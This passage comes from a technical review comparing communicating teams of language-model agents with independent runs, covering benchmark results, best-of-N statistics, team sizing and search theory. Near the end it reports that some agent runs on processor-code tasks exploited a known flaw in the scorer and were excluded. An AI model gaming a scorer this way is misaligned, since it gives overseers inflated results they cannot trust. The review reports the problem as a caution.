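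On Terminal-Bench 2.0, communicating pairs did slightly worse than two independent agents. Park and colleagues attribute this to limited feedback, since the official grader runs only after the agents have stopped and the checks they can run earlier are incomplete. One task asks for the eigenvector belonging to a matrix's largest eigenvalue, but the available check confirms only that the agents have found an eigenvector. Another task involves setting up a mailing list, and its check covers subscribing but not unsubscribing or delivering announcements. An agent that passes such a check can't tell whether it has made progress worth sharing, so the task behaves like one with a single step.

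The explanation is plausible but untested, because Park and colleagues did not repeat the task with the full grader available. Team size could matter as much. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues found that two communicating agents gained almost nothing from sharing, even with a scorer they could consult. When classifying the nodes of a graph, pairs scored 57.4 after six hours, and the better of two independent agents scored 57.6. The Terminal-Bench pairs also shared one environment, so one agent could spoil the other's work.

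A separate scorer may not always be necessary. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Zou (2026) let teams of agents learn from practice problems how to divide up a discussion, then tested them on five maths and physics benchmarks. The teams averaged 66.7%. Picking a right answer whenever any member had given one independently would have scored 59.0%, so the teams must have solved some problems that no member solved alone. Zou also measured how well teams could distinguish right reasoning from wrong on eight benchmarks, and this closely tracked their gains over their strongest member (a rank correlation of 0.90). Park and colleagues propose the same condition, except that here the agents do the checking themselves. Zou's results also go against most of the debate results on short questions. But the comparison with perfect picking isn't at equal compute. At equal compute,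 the strongest member working alone averaged 58.7%, and perfect picking among that many samples could have scored higher.

### Whether communication explains the gains

Team agents in these tests could read each other's notes, but they also received instructions that solo agents did not. They were told to take distinct approaches. They were also told to record every score, abandon an approach after three attempts without progress, and never stop while time remains, all of which would be good advice for an agent working alone. Park and colleagues' ablations vary the number of actions but not the prompt. A fairer control would give each solo agent the same advice, a different assigned approach and a private log. If that closed much of the gap, the teams' advantage would come more from planning and variety than from sharing findings.

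In the games, a communicating agent that got too far ahead of its slowest teammate also had to wait for the others to catch up before acting again. This made it more likely that teammates would learn of a discovery before they had used up their own allowance. Independent agents didn't have to wait, and wouldn't have benefited from it. A team without this rule might do worse than the published figures.

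Memory could also be part of the explanation. A shared log preserves what an agent has learned even when its own context fills up, and small changes to memory have had very large effects on this benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. With this method and a second attempt at games that had gone badly, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 95.4% without any change to the model.

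By September, newer models solved the benchmark easily. According to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning between steps and 62.7% with only its own written notes. Teams of five Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 13.6% on the same metric, though on a different set of games. On these games, using a stronger model with good memory raises scores much more than giving a weaker model teammates, and communication can't improve much on scores near 100%. Park and colleagues' results show how communication affects agents working near the limit of their ability. The packing and digit tasks are better evidence that communication can also help where scores have no fixed maximum.

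The most useful check comes from a separate set of experiments with a much simpler protocol. Wang and colleagues added only a short note to each agent's prompt. It included the number of peers, a request to post clear wins and failures with the exact change and measured score, and a suggestion to look through the forum before a new experiment. There were no slots and no rule about distinct approaches. A single team of ten still beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of 12 tasks. On eight tasks where Wang and colleagues also ran teams of two to nine, the average team beat the best of the same number of independent agents in 48 of 65 combinations of task and team size.

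Winning 8 of 12 is only modest evidence, since a fair coin would do at least as well about one time in five, and the 65 combinations reuse the same tasks and solo runs. Some of the individual margins are more persuasive. On a task that required filling in missing proofs for the proof checker Lean, an average team of ten scored 23.2 out of 100, against 12.2 for the best of ten agents working alone. On one task that required writing fast code for a graphics processor, 8 of 10 teams beat the best of 100 independent agents. So the benefit does not depend on Park and colleagues' elaborate prompt, although a forum, like a log, can serve as extra memory.

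The four losses fit the idea of verified progress sharing fairly well. In one task, nearly every attempt failed to produce valid code and scored zero, so agents had little progress to share. In another, ten independent agents already came within a few per cent of the best score any method reached. The other two losses occurred because scores varied so much between teams that an average team fell below the best of ten independent agents, even though the best of five teams beat the best of 50 independent agents.

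## The case for many small teams kept apart

In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents must locate a hidden source of groundwater pollution from monitoring-well readings. An average team of ten scored 76.5, slightly below the 79.9 expected from the best of ten independent agents. But the best of five such teams scored 98.2, while the best of 50 independent agents scored 87.9. Teams did better than single agents on average, but their scores varied a lot, so the result of running just one team depends heavily on chance. Wang and colleagues therefore favour splitting a large budget among many small, separate teams.

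The island model, an older idea from evolutionary computation, splits a population of candidate solutions into semi-isolated groups that exchange members only occasionally. *TIDE* (2026) explains that this keeps the whole population from settling too early on one solution. Research on human organizations makes a similar case for isolated subgroups. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) ran several teams of agents on the same task at once. Stopping when the first team finished made the work up to 2.2 times faster with no loss of accuracy, and combining the teams' results increased the number of tasks completed. Encouraging teams to follow different plans brought no gain over plain repetition.

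Wang and colleagues tested agents on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for graphics processors, filling in Lean proofs, exploiting a browser flaw and designing a stiff cantilever. Their main model was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model they ran on their own hardware. Each agent worked in its own sandbox for 12 hours (six on the browser task). On most tasks, agents could submit attempts to a judge as they worked and keep their best score, but on load balancing and active learning, the judge graded only the final file. Each task had about 100 solo runs and 10 or 11 runs by teams of ten.

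### How the best of several runs grows

A simple model explains why small teams could beat both extremes. Suppose the scores of one kind of run follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score equals μ + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, so the highest of N scores equals μ plus σ times the highest of N draws. Its expected value is

E[best of N] = μ + σ a_N,

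where a_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The chance that all N draws fall below z is Φ(z)^N, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and therefore

a_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral has no closed form for general N, but a computer evaluates it easily. It gives 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200.

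A rough argument shows why extra runs add so little. The best of N draws tends to lie near the level u that one draw in N exceeds. The upper tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly like e^(−u²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives u ≈ √(2 ln N), which grows slowly. The approximation is too high for practical calculations (3.03 instead of 2.51 at N = 100). By exact calculation, going from ten runs to 100 adds 0.97σ to the expected best, and doubling from 100 to 200 adds another 0.24σ.

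A budget of B agents pays for B/k teams of size k. If those teams have mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, the expected best score is

V_k(B) = μ_k + σ_k a_(B/k) ≈ μ_k + σ_k √(2 ln(B/k)).

With k = 1, there are the most runs to choose from, but each has the low mean of a single agent. With k = B, there is only one team, and because a_1 = 0, the expected result is that team's mean. Intermediate team sizes leave fewer runs to choose from than k = 1, but each run has a higher mean.

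The more agents are available, the smaller the advantage in mean that teams need. If teams of ten have the same spread as single agents, their mean must be 1.54σ higher to beat independent runs with ten agents in total, 1.09σ higher with 50, 0.97σ with 100 and 0.73σ with 1,000. Teams that raise the mean by 1σ would therefore do worse than independent runs with 50 agents and slightly better with 100. Teams are hardest to justify when few agents are available, because the first few independent runs bring most of the gain from selection.

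The scores need to follow a normal distribution only in the upper tail, because when N is large the best result nearly always comes from there. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) make only this assumption in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, where they use the same formula to predict the best of N language-model answers. In two sets of 5,000 answers that they plotted, the upper tail closely matched a normal curve, although the bulk of the scores was irregular.

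### A worked example

On Graph Node Classification, agents write a program that labels the nodes of a network. Single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For 100 agents the formula predicts

- independent agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

Selection adds about 30 points for the independent agents and 13 for the teams, but the teams start 27 points higher. The predicted gain was 12.7%, and the measured gain was about 17%. The same means and spreads also predict the results for smaller budgets.

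| Agents | Independent, predicted | Independent, measured | Teams of ten, predicted | Teams of ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| 50 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| 100 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

Comparing by number of agents slightly favors the teams, because their members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents, depending on the task. On this task the difference could hardly change the outcome, since even 200 independent agents would have a predicted best of only 84.5.

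### Results on the 12 tasks

Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. If neither method were better, the teams would win at least 10 tasks about one time in fifty. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how far teams of ten led or trailed the same number of independent agents.

| Task | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proofs | +90% | +159% | +188% |
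| Processor code: attention layer | +17% | +30% | +40% |
| Processor code: vision network | +19% | +30% | +32% |
| Groundwater source | −4% | +12% | +22% |
| Graph node classification | +14% | +17% | +17% |
| Browser exploit | +8% | +11% | +17% |
| Load balancing | −11% | +6% | +9% |
| Gravity inversion | +6% | +6% | +5% |
| Cantilever design | +5% | +2% | +2% |
| Ad placement | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
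| Active learning | +2% | +1% | −2% |
| Processor code: decoding | −25% | −4% | −8% |
| Median | +6% | +8% | +13% |

The average gain at 100 agents is 27%, but most of that comes from the Lean task. Without it, the average is 12%, and the median over all 12 tasks is 13%. Teams may do so well on Lean because the score is the share of missing proofs an agent has filled in, and an agent can copy a teammate's completed proof straight into its own project.

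On the attention-layer task, running more independent agents helped little. The best of ten agents scored 11.2 and the best of 100 only 11.8, because solo scores cluster just below 12. An average team of ten scored 13.1, and the best of ten teams scored 16.5. On load balancing, the teams' advantage came from the variation in their scores. An average team scored 0.643, well below the 0.720 expected from the best of ten agents, but the best of ten teams reached 0.820, compared with 0.750 for the best of 100 agents.

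Teams win only 8 of 12 tasks in the 10-agent column, which is the same comparison Park and colleagues made, so some of the teams' advantage appears only when the budget covers several teams. This matches the model's prediction that the gain in mean needed to justify a team shrinks as the budget grows.

### How large each team should be

The formula cannot give the best team size until experiments measure the mean and spread of scores for each size. It does show that, if the spread stays the same, adding a member to every team helps only if it raises the average score by more than about σ_k / (k √(2 ln(B/k))). With 100 agents in teams of ten, an eleventh member would have to raise the average by more than roughly 0.05σ. This threshold falls as B grows, so larger budgets should favour larger teams.

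Wang and colleagues checked this on eight tasks with budgets of 20, 30 and 50 agents and teams of up to ten. Teams of ten did best at every budget on node classification and the browser exploit. On gravity inversion, load balancing and ad placement, the best team size was between two and six with 20 or 30 agents, and ten with 50. Teams of three to five did best at every budget on the groundwater, Lean and active learning tasks. Wherever the best size changed, it grew with the budget.

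They also tried much larger teams on four tasks, using 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four. Consistent with the model, scores on the attention-layer task rose and then fell as team size increased: 11.8 for independent agents, 13.9 for twenty teams of five, 16.5 for ten teams of ten and 14.5 for two teams of 50. On gravity inversion, every arrangement from independent agents to two teams of 50 scored within three points of the others, and only the single team of 100 was clearly worse, at 27.5.

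Node classification doesn't fit the pattern well. Twenty teams of five scored 77.6, less than independent agents, while two teams of 50 both scored 100, the maximum. Larger teams look better on this task, though the evidence is only two runs. The evidence against a single team of 100 is also weak, with two runs per task and only one on the attention layer. Those teams also had a worse forum, because members of small teams could see the title of every post, while members of teams of 64 and 100 saw only the newest 100 titles and any unread ones. A better way of organizing thousands of posts might make large teams more competitive.

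Copying is a likely reason for diminishing returns. In one team of nine on the groundwater task, six of the other eight members resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. The verifier then has little left to choose between. Announcing experiments in advance prevented only some of the duplication. In two runs where Wang and colleagues could match announcements to submissions, a third of the announcements named settings that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

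*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found similar limits on short questions, where the benefit of adding agents leveled off at three to five agents on easier problems and at around ten on harder ones. The similarity may be a coincidence, because those agents answered questions with fixed answers and had no long search to share.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger team, of 1,000 agents, that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The formula does not cover a project like this, because it assumes that every team attempts the whole task and only the best attempt counts. A long proof splits into many smaller results, all of which the project needs. Ten separate teams would prove many of the same results, and keeping only the best team's work would discard anything that only the other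 teams had proved. But not every divisible task suits large teams. Wang and colleagues' Lean task also splits into separate proofs, and teams of three to five did best on it at budgets of up to 50 agents.

### Longer runs and other models

Another way to put more agent-hours into each attempt is to let one agent work longer. On node classification, Wang and colleagues compared one agent working for 12 hours with two agents working for six, which uses the same number of agent-hours. They took the six-hour scores partway through 12-hour runs, so the agents were not pacing themselves for a six-hour deadline. The second six hours raised the average solo score only from 52.0 to 52.7. A communicating pair averaged 57.4 after six hours, but two independent agents did just as well, so the benefit came from the second attempt and not from sharing.

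Pairs did score higher at larger budgets. At 120 agent-hours, the best of ten pairs scored 75.5, compared with 71.4 for the best of 20 independent six-hour agents. This lead could easily be luck, because 75.5 is the highest score among only ten pairs. The normal model predicts the opposite order, with 69.8 for the pairs and 71.6 for the independent agents.

Another option is to buy a stronger model. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol runs, teams of Qwen agents outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. On gravity inversion, for example, four Qwen teams reached 29.0 and five GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached 19.7. But on the attention-layer task, one GPT-5.6 Sol run scored 20.2, a higher score than ten Qwen teams reached together. The result of four out of eight holds when Qwen agents are charged for processor time, but at list prices per token, Qwen matches or beats the stronger model on six of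 the eight tasks.

The most serious challenge to the method comes from Wang and colleagues' own tests of a second model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on eight of the tasks. Teams of ten led at every budget on the groundwater and attention-layer tasks. They also led on the vision-network task, but their advantage shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100, although the Qwen results had suggested it would grow. Teams and independent agents tied on three tasks. On the browser exploit, independent agents led until both sides reached the maximum score. On the Lean task, where Qwen teams had nearly tripled the independent agents' score, independent DeepSeek agents were about a point ahead at every budget.

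Two of these results come with caveats. On load balancing, one of the ties, the independent agents ran for about eight hours instead of 12 because of a technical limit, which should have helped the teams. On the attention-layer task, one team scored 31.8, far above all the others, and the best-of-ten figure depends heavily on that score. The DeepSeek results support teams much less strongly than the Qwen results do, so a user can't assume that a gain found with one model will carry over to another.

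### Teams with a manager

Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager for nine workers, who did not communicate with one another. Their prompt encouraged variety by telling the manager to treat its workers as a portfolio of different bets. These orchestrated teams still scored below both flat teams and independent agents at every budget on all three tasks tested. On the groundwater task, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4, less than the average flat team.

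Workers lost time waiting for instructions, and every finding had to pass through one manager. The manager's own solutions did not count, so each team had nine candidates instead of ten. A stronger manager might do better. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol outscored a single agent at rebuilding programs, though they cost three to seven times as much.

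Leaders rarely emerged without being appointed. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of 707 flat Qwen runs. In the run that Wang and colleagues studied closely, the leader organized an efficient relay between teammates but also kept one of them mostly waiting for about 50 minutes. The team finished fourth out of ten teams of its size.

### How far to trust the numbers

The best score among ten teams and the best among 100 independent agents each depend heavily on a single run, because each pool holds only about as many runs as are drawn from it. If node-classification scores are normally distributed, each of these figures would have a standard deviation of about five points across repeats of the experiment. The measured lead of 13.6 points is nearly twice the standard deviation of the difference, which is good but not overwhelming evidence for a single task. The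 50-agent comparison varies less because it averages over many subsets of each pool, and teams won 11 of 12 tasks in that comparison.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) show in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* that a few runs can mislead. They tested 30 ways of organizing a language model's search for better programs, comparing five runs of each with 30 to 100 runs of a simple baseline. Across 12 pairs of model and problem, the most promising method had a p-value of 0.023, which would normally count as significant. Correcting for the number of methods tested raised it to 0.68. The versions that used several parallel islands ranked lowest. This is only indirect evidence about agent teams, because the islands exchanged solutions and those versions also included other changes.

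In the same study, Gupta and colleagues started 12 runs with different methods and cut them to five, two and one after the first, second and third quarters of the run. This used no more resources than five complete runs and averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.54% for completing five runs with different methods. The result suggests that a user could stop weak teams early and use the saved resources to start more. Wang and colleagues ran every team to its deadline, so they did not test this.

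Many of the scores are also far from normally distributed. A team of ten had a higher mean than a single agent on all 12 tasks, by between 0.5 and 4.4 solo standard deviations, but the formula correctly predicted which side would win on only nine. On nine tasks, its prediction for the best of 100 agents was higher than any agent had scored. Failed runs cause part of this error, because they stretch the lower tail and inflate σ without making high scores more likely. A ceiling on scores, like the one near 12 on the attention-layer task, also makes the prediction too high. The model therefore tends to overestimate independent agents and underestimate the teams' advantage. Fitting only the upper tail, as Li and colleagues do, should help, but ten team runs provide very few upper-tail scores to fit.

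Teams also need enough time to find something worth sharing. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B agents 50 model calls per problem to find formulas that fit data. Splitting the calls among ten independent agents instead of giving them all to one reduced the error by a geometric mean of about fivefold, though the median improvement was only about 1.3-fold. Five agents that read one another's proposals did not clearly beat five independent agents, and passing proposals around a ring made the results worse. Each of the five had only ten calls, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed 12 hours.

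Finally, keeping the best team requires a trustworthy verifier. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) proves that selection can favour wrong answers, even when they score lower on average, if their scores are spread widely enough. Suppose a flawed scorer gives correct answers a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. With one answer of each kind, the correct one usually wins. With 100 of each, the best correct answer has an expected score of 3.5 and the best wrong answer 5.0, so additional runs make the final choice worse. Wang and colleagues met a version of this problem on two of their three processor-code tasks, where some runs found a known exploit in the scorer. They excluded those runs, but a user who kept the highest-scoring team could easily have picked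 one of them.

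## Mathematical results on searching with and without communication

The formula for the best of several teams uses each team's average score as an input, so it doesn't show why communicating agents should score higher on average than non-communicating ones. Mathematical models of search offer some reasons. They replace language-model agents with much simpler searchers, so researchers can prove when communication saves time and how much.

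### Tasks with several steps

Suppose a task needs m discoveries in a fixed order, and one agent takes a mean time T to make each of them. The relay model in Park and colleagues' paper becomes easy to calculate if we also assume that these times are exponentially distributed, which means that an agent that has searched for an hour without success is no closer to the discovery than one that has just started. The model still assumes that sharing is instant and uses no resources, and that agents reliably recognize progress and never duplicate work.

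If one agent takes time T on average to make a discovery, the first of k agents looking for it succeeds after T/k on average. A team that shares every discovery therefore makes m discoveries, one after another, in an average of mT/k. If m = 1, the fastest of k independent agents takes just as long. If m = 10 and k = 5, the team takes 2T, while the fastest of five independent agents takes about 6.6T because it has to make all ten discoveries itself.

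| Discoveries needed | Five agents that share | Fastest of five independent agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2T | 0.2T | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4T | 0.7T | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2T | 6.6T | 3.3 |
| 100 | 20T | 89T | 4.4 |

On a short task, one of the five independent agents may get lucky and finish early. Over 100 steps, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and all five take about the same time. An agent's total time over m steps has mean mT and standard deviation √m·T, so on long tasks the fastest of k takes roughly mT − a_k√m·T, where a_k is the slowly growing maximum of k normal draws that also limits best-of-n. The team's advantage therefore approaches k as tasks get longer, but never exceeds it. On ARC-AGI-3, too, the advantage of teams of five over the best of five independent agents grew from 1.2 times on early levels to 3.6 times on complete games.

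Sharing shortens the search in this illustration, but it uses as much total agent time as a single agent. Five sharing agents that finish in 2T use 10T of agent time, the same as one agent would need, while five independent agents use 33T. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports a similar result for language-model agents on a scheduling problem. Four agents that shared a database of candidate solutions found good ones sooner than one agent did, but the model costs were no lower. A user without a deadline could therefore give the whole budget to one agent, provided that it keeps making progress. Real agents often don't. The solo agents in Wang and colleagues' node-classification test barely improved in their second six hours.

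The illustration also assumes that the time each step takes depends on luck. If every agent took exactly T to complete a step, five agents would take as long as one, whether or not they communicated. Some research steps are close to this, such as waiting for a training run of fixed length to finish.

*Scientific Collaboration* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2015) studies a similar model of human scientists, but one in which they can duplicate each other's work. In each unit of time, a researcher completes the current step with probability p, and collaborators share every completed step. Because two collaborators sometimes complete the same step at once, the probability that at least one of them completes it is 1 − (1−p)², which is less than 2p. With p = 0.5 and 100 steps, collaborating raised each researcher's reward per unit of time by about 50%. A pair would gain nearly 90% in the illustration,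 where nobody duplicates work.

In Boyer-Kassem and Imbert's model, merging two groups always makes the community faster, so one large team is best. Wang and colleagues' results with teams of 100 did not match this prediction. This may be because every researcher in the model has an independent chance at each step, however large the group, while agents that copy one another lose that independence.

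### Options with noisy scores

The illustration assumes that agents recognise a discovery when they see one. In practice they may have only a noisy measurement, such as a benchmark score that varies between training runs. In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013) studied how much faster k players can find the best option from noisy measurements. A multi-armed bandit is a set of n slot-machine arms, each with an unknown average reward. The players want to find the best arm, or one whose average is within ε of the best, using as few pulls per player as possible. Telling apart two arms whose averages differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² pulls, so a difference of 0.01 requires on the order of 10,000 pulls.

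If the players never communicate, each has to solve the whole problem, so there is no speed-up. A majority vote at the end doesn't help, because it succeeds only if each player has a reasonable chance of finding the best arm alone, and that already takes about as many pulls as solving the whole problem. Dividing the arms among the players also fails, because most of the difficulty may lie in telling the top two arms apart, and one player could receive both.

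Hillel and colleagues found a method that lets k players find the best of n arms √k times faster than a single player, with each player sending only one message, after all the pulls are over. Each player chooses a random subset of 6n/√k arms, uses half its pulls to look for the best arm in the subset, and uses the other half to measure that arm more precisely. It then reports the arm and its average reward. The players drop every arm that √k or fewer of them reported and choose the remaining arm with the highest pooled average. Smaller subsets need fewer pulls, but many of them still contain the best arm. Hillel and colleagues also proved that no method with a single exchange at the end can do substantially better in general.

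To become k times faster, the players have to communicate while they search. In round r, they all sample the remaining arms equally often, pool their results, and drop the arms that appear more than 2^(−r) worse than the best. After about log₂(1/ε) rounds, only arms within ε of the best remain. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 100 players with ε = 0.01 search about ten times faster with one exchange at the end and about 100 times faster with eight rounds.

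These results support independent runs more than they may seem to. In the √k method, no agent reads the others' results until the work is over, so a user could get the same benefit by giving independent agents different parts of the problem and pooling their measurements. Only the improvement from √k to k requires communication during the search, and a few exchanges are enough, so agents might need to check a forum only occasionally.

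The argument depends on noise. If a single pull revealed an arm's exact value, k players could each test n/k arms and report once at the end, which would already be k times faster. The bandit results therefore provide no reason for agents to communicate while they work when they have an exact scorer, as in Park and colleagues' packing task. But bandit players choose from a fixed list of arms, and testing one arm never creates a better one. Language-model agents invent their options as they go and often build new ones from old ones. Bandit theory leaves out this process, which is the main benefit of sharing in the relay model.

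### Searches that can get stuck

In the models so far, an agent that works long enough eventually succeeds, and k communicating agents are at most k times faster than one. The benefit can be far greater when an agent can get permanently stuck.

Lässig and Sudholt proved this in 2010 for evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a candidate solution and keep those that don't lower its score. They used the island model, with its semi-isolated populations. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) explains the problem they constructed. A solution is a string of bits divided into b blocks, which the algorithm has to solve from left to right. It can raise the score by collecting either ones or zeros at the start of each block. Both work equally well at first, but zeros stop adding to the score after a certain number. An island that has collected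 that many zeros can improve only by flipping all of them at once, which is extremely unlikely.

An island alone has about a one-in-two chance of choosing ones in each block, so it gets all b blocks right with probability about 2^(−b). Suppose 20 islands face 20 blocks, and after each block the islands that chose wrongly copy one that chose correctly. The group fails only if all 20 islands choose wrongly in the same block, so its chance of success is (1 − 2^(−20))^20, or 99.998%. If the islands run independently instead, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 2^(−20))^20, or 0.002%.

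This example simplifies the theorem, in which islands can copy only from their neighbours in a network. With suitable settings, islands that exchange solutions almost certainly find the best solution in time that grows no faster than the square of the string's length. Independent islands almost certainly need exponential time. A single large population does too, because it fills up with near-copies that all share the same choice.

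The islands succeed only if they exchange solutions at the right times. If they exchange too early, before ones score higher than zeros, an island on the wrong track can overwrite one on the right track. Long isolation also lets random changes build up in the later blocks, so islands that have just copied the same solution still make separate choices in the next block.

Sudholt also describes a problem on which frequent exchange removes almost all the benefit of having several islands. The algorithm has to find a route that crosses each of a network's m edges exactly once. At one junction it has a one-in-three chance of extending the route in the wrong direction, and then it needs on the order of m⁴ steps instead of m³. The chance that six independent runs all go wrong is only 1 in 729, so a few runs are enough to avoid most of the delay. But if the islands exchange solutions too often, the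 first one to reach the junction can spread its choice to all the others before any of them improves on it. The task has only one important decision, so an island that makes it correctly has little to gain from the others.

Language-model agents are less likely than these islands to stay stuck, because they can notice that an approach has stopped working and return to an earlier version. But copies of one model may all prefer the same wrong approach, whereas the islands choose at random. If every agent gets stuck in the same place, none has a better solution for the others to copy.

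Most agent teams let their members read one another's work at any time, which resembles very frequent exchange between islands. But Wang and colleagues' teams never exchanged anything with other teams. Lässig and Sudholt's result suggests trying something in between, such as teams that work separately for several hours, copy the leading team's solution and then separate again. The result does not establish that this would work for language models, because Lässig and Sudholt designed their problem to require both isolation and exchange.

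### Hints on a shared board

Agents can also share partial results without copying a whole solution. In 1991, Clearwater, Huberman and Hogg tested this with simple programs that solved puzzles and posted hints for one another. Their results suggested that k cooperating agents could be more than k times as fast as one.

Fontanari (2017) revisited the experiment in *Reputation blackboard systems* with the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT and came to a different conclusion. Each letter stands for a different digit, and only one of the 3,628,800 possible assignments makes the sum correct. A hint is a set of digits that makes one column add up, allowing for a carried 1. Six of the 351 possible hints belong to the solution. At each step, an agent picks a random hint from the board, changes its own assignment to match, and posts any new hints in the result. If it already uses the chosen hint, it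 starts again from a random assignment.

The board made the search about ten times faster than random guessing. But the total number of steps across all agents was nearly the same for one agent as for 100, so a single agent with a board got the same tenfold benefit. That agent filled the board with every possible hint in about 13,000 steps, while solving the puzzle took about 360,000. For most of the search, agents had nothing new to tell one another, and the board served only as a memory.

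Fontanari then made agents more likely to pick hints posted by agents with better-scoring assignments. One agent working alone needed about 15,000 steps, 200 times fewer than random guessing. A group of 100 finished about eight times sooner than the single agent but took roughly 190,000 steps in total, nearly 13 times as many. Fontanari attributes the extra steps to duplicated work and to misleading hints from agents stuck on assignments that scored well but were wrong.

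A shared log may likewise help language-model agents partly by serving as a memory, but the effect is probably smaller because their contexts already record what they have tried. The puzzle agents remember only their current assignment and the board, and they can't reason about which hints are compatible, which a language model could do easily.

Groups can save work as well as time when agents copy directly from better-scoring peers. Fontanari (2014), in *Imitative learning as a connector of collective brains*, found that the best combination of group size and copying rate cut total work thirtyfold compared with independent search. The best group had around 15 members. With a poor combination, copying greatly harmed the search. The best size depends on how many possible solutions a puzzle has, so the number 15 has no significance for language models.

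### When one agent's failure helps another

A report of a failed attempt saves work only if it rules out something that other agents would have tried. If an agent reports a wrong password, the others can rule out only that password. But if it reports that a component is not causing a fault, the others can rule out every explanation that involves that component.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, calculated how much communication a search needs in order to eliminate wrong explanations faster than they multiply. In each round, every surviving explanation branches into b more detailed ones. If each agent tests one explanation per round and hears from d others, and each reported result has probability q of ruling out a given wrong explanation, the number of wrong explanations changes by a factor of about

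r = b(1 − q)^d.

The number falls when r is below 1. For small q, this requires d to be greater than about ln(b)/q. With b = 2 and q = 0.1, an agent needs to hear from at least seven others.

The value of q depends on the problem's structure. In a tree-shaped problem, each question depends on the answers to earlier ones, so a failure on one branch gives no information about the others. With two branches at every level, q falls to about one in 1,000 by level ten, and an agent would have to hear from about 700 others. If the parts of an explanation can combine freely, q rises as the search goes deeper, because a more detailed explanation has more parts that a peer could have ruled out. Sharing failures should therefore be most useful when many candidate solutions reuse the same parts.

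Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on three problems of this last kind, including finding a fault in a module of aircraft collision-avoidance software and working out which forces drive a physical system. Simple rule-based agents matched the predictions closely, although on the physics problem they needed on average 17% more communication than predicted. Language-model agents matched the predictions only partly. Some did not report their results, and some herded towards the same explanations. The theory assumes that agents share every result and choose what to test at random, so it describes what communication could achieve if agents used it well.

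### When each agent sees only part of the input

In the results so far, every searcher can work on the whole problem. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the input among agents, as a user might divide a very long document. Each agent then has evidence that the others lack, so messages can carry new information.

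They analysed idealised versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and compared total computation, elapsed time and number of messages on three kinds of task.

| Task | Effect of using more agents |
|---|---|
| Recall: find one entry in a long list | Longer lists become manageable, with almost no communication and no saving in time |
| State tracking: follow a sequence of changes | Elapsed time falls, but the number of messages grows with the number of agents |
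| Multi-step lookup: use each answer to find the next | Elapsed time and the number of messages both grow with the number of steps |

Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is an example of state tracking. One agent needs about 1,024 steps to process 1,024 bits. If 32 agents take 32 bits each, they can finish their parts at the same time in about 32 steps and then combine the results in pairs over five more rounds, for a total of about 37 steps. Adding agents doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps in a lookup such as "Who is the boss of George's friend?", because no agent can look for the boss until one has found the friend.

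A team reduces total computation by at most a constant factor in each of these tasks. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that one agent can reproduce any team's procedure with about the same computation by carrying out each member's steps in turn. The benefit of a team is that it can finish sooner and handle longer inputs, as in the illustration with m discoveries.

Communication has a large advantage over voting for computing the parity of N bits. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that if every voter reads all N bits but can reason for only about log N steps, the number of voters needed grows exponentially with some power of N, whereas N communicating agents can compute parity in about log N steps. The result does not extend to best-of-n, because parity has only two possible answers and with a verifier it would be enough to try both. It also depends on the limit on each voter's reasoning,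 since a single agent with enough steps would get the answer right alone.

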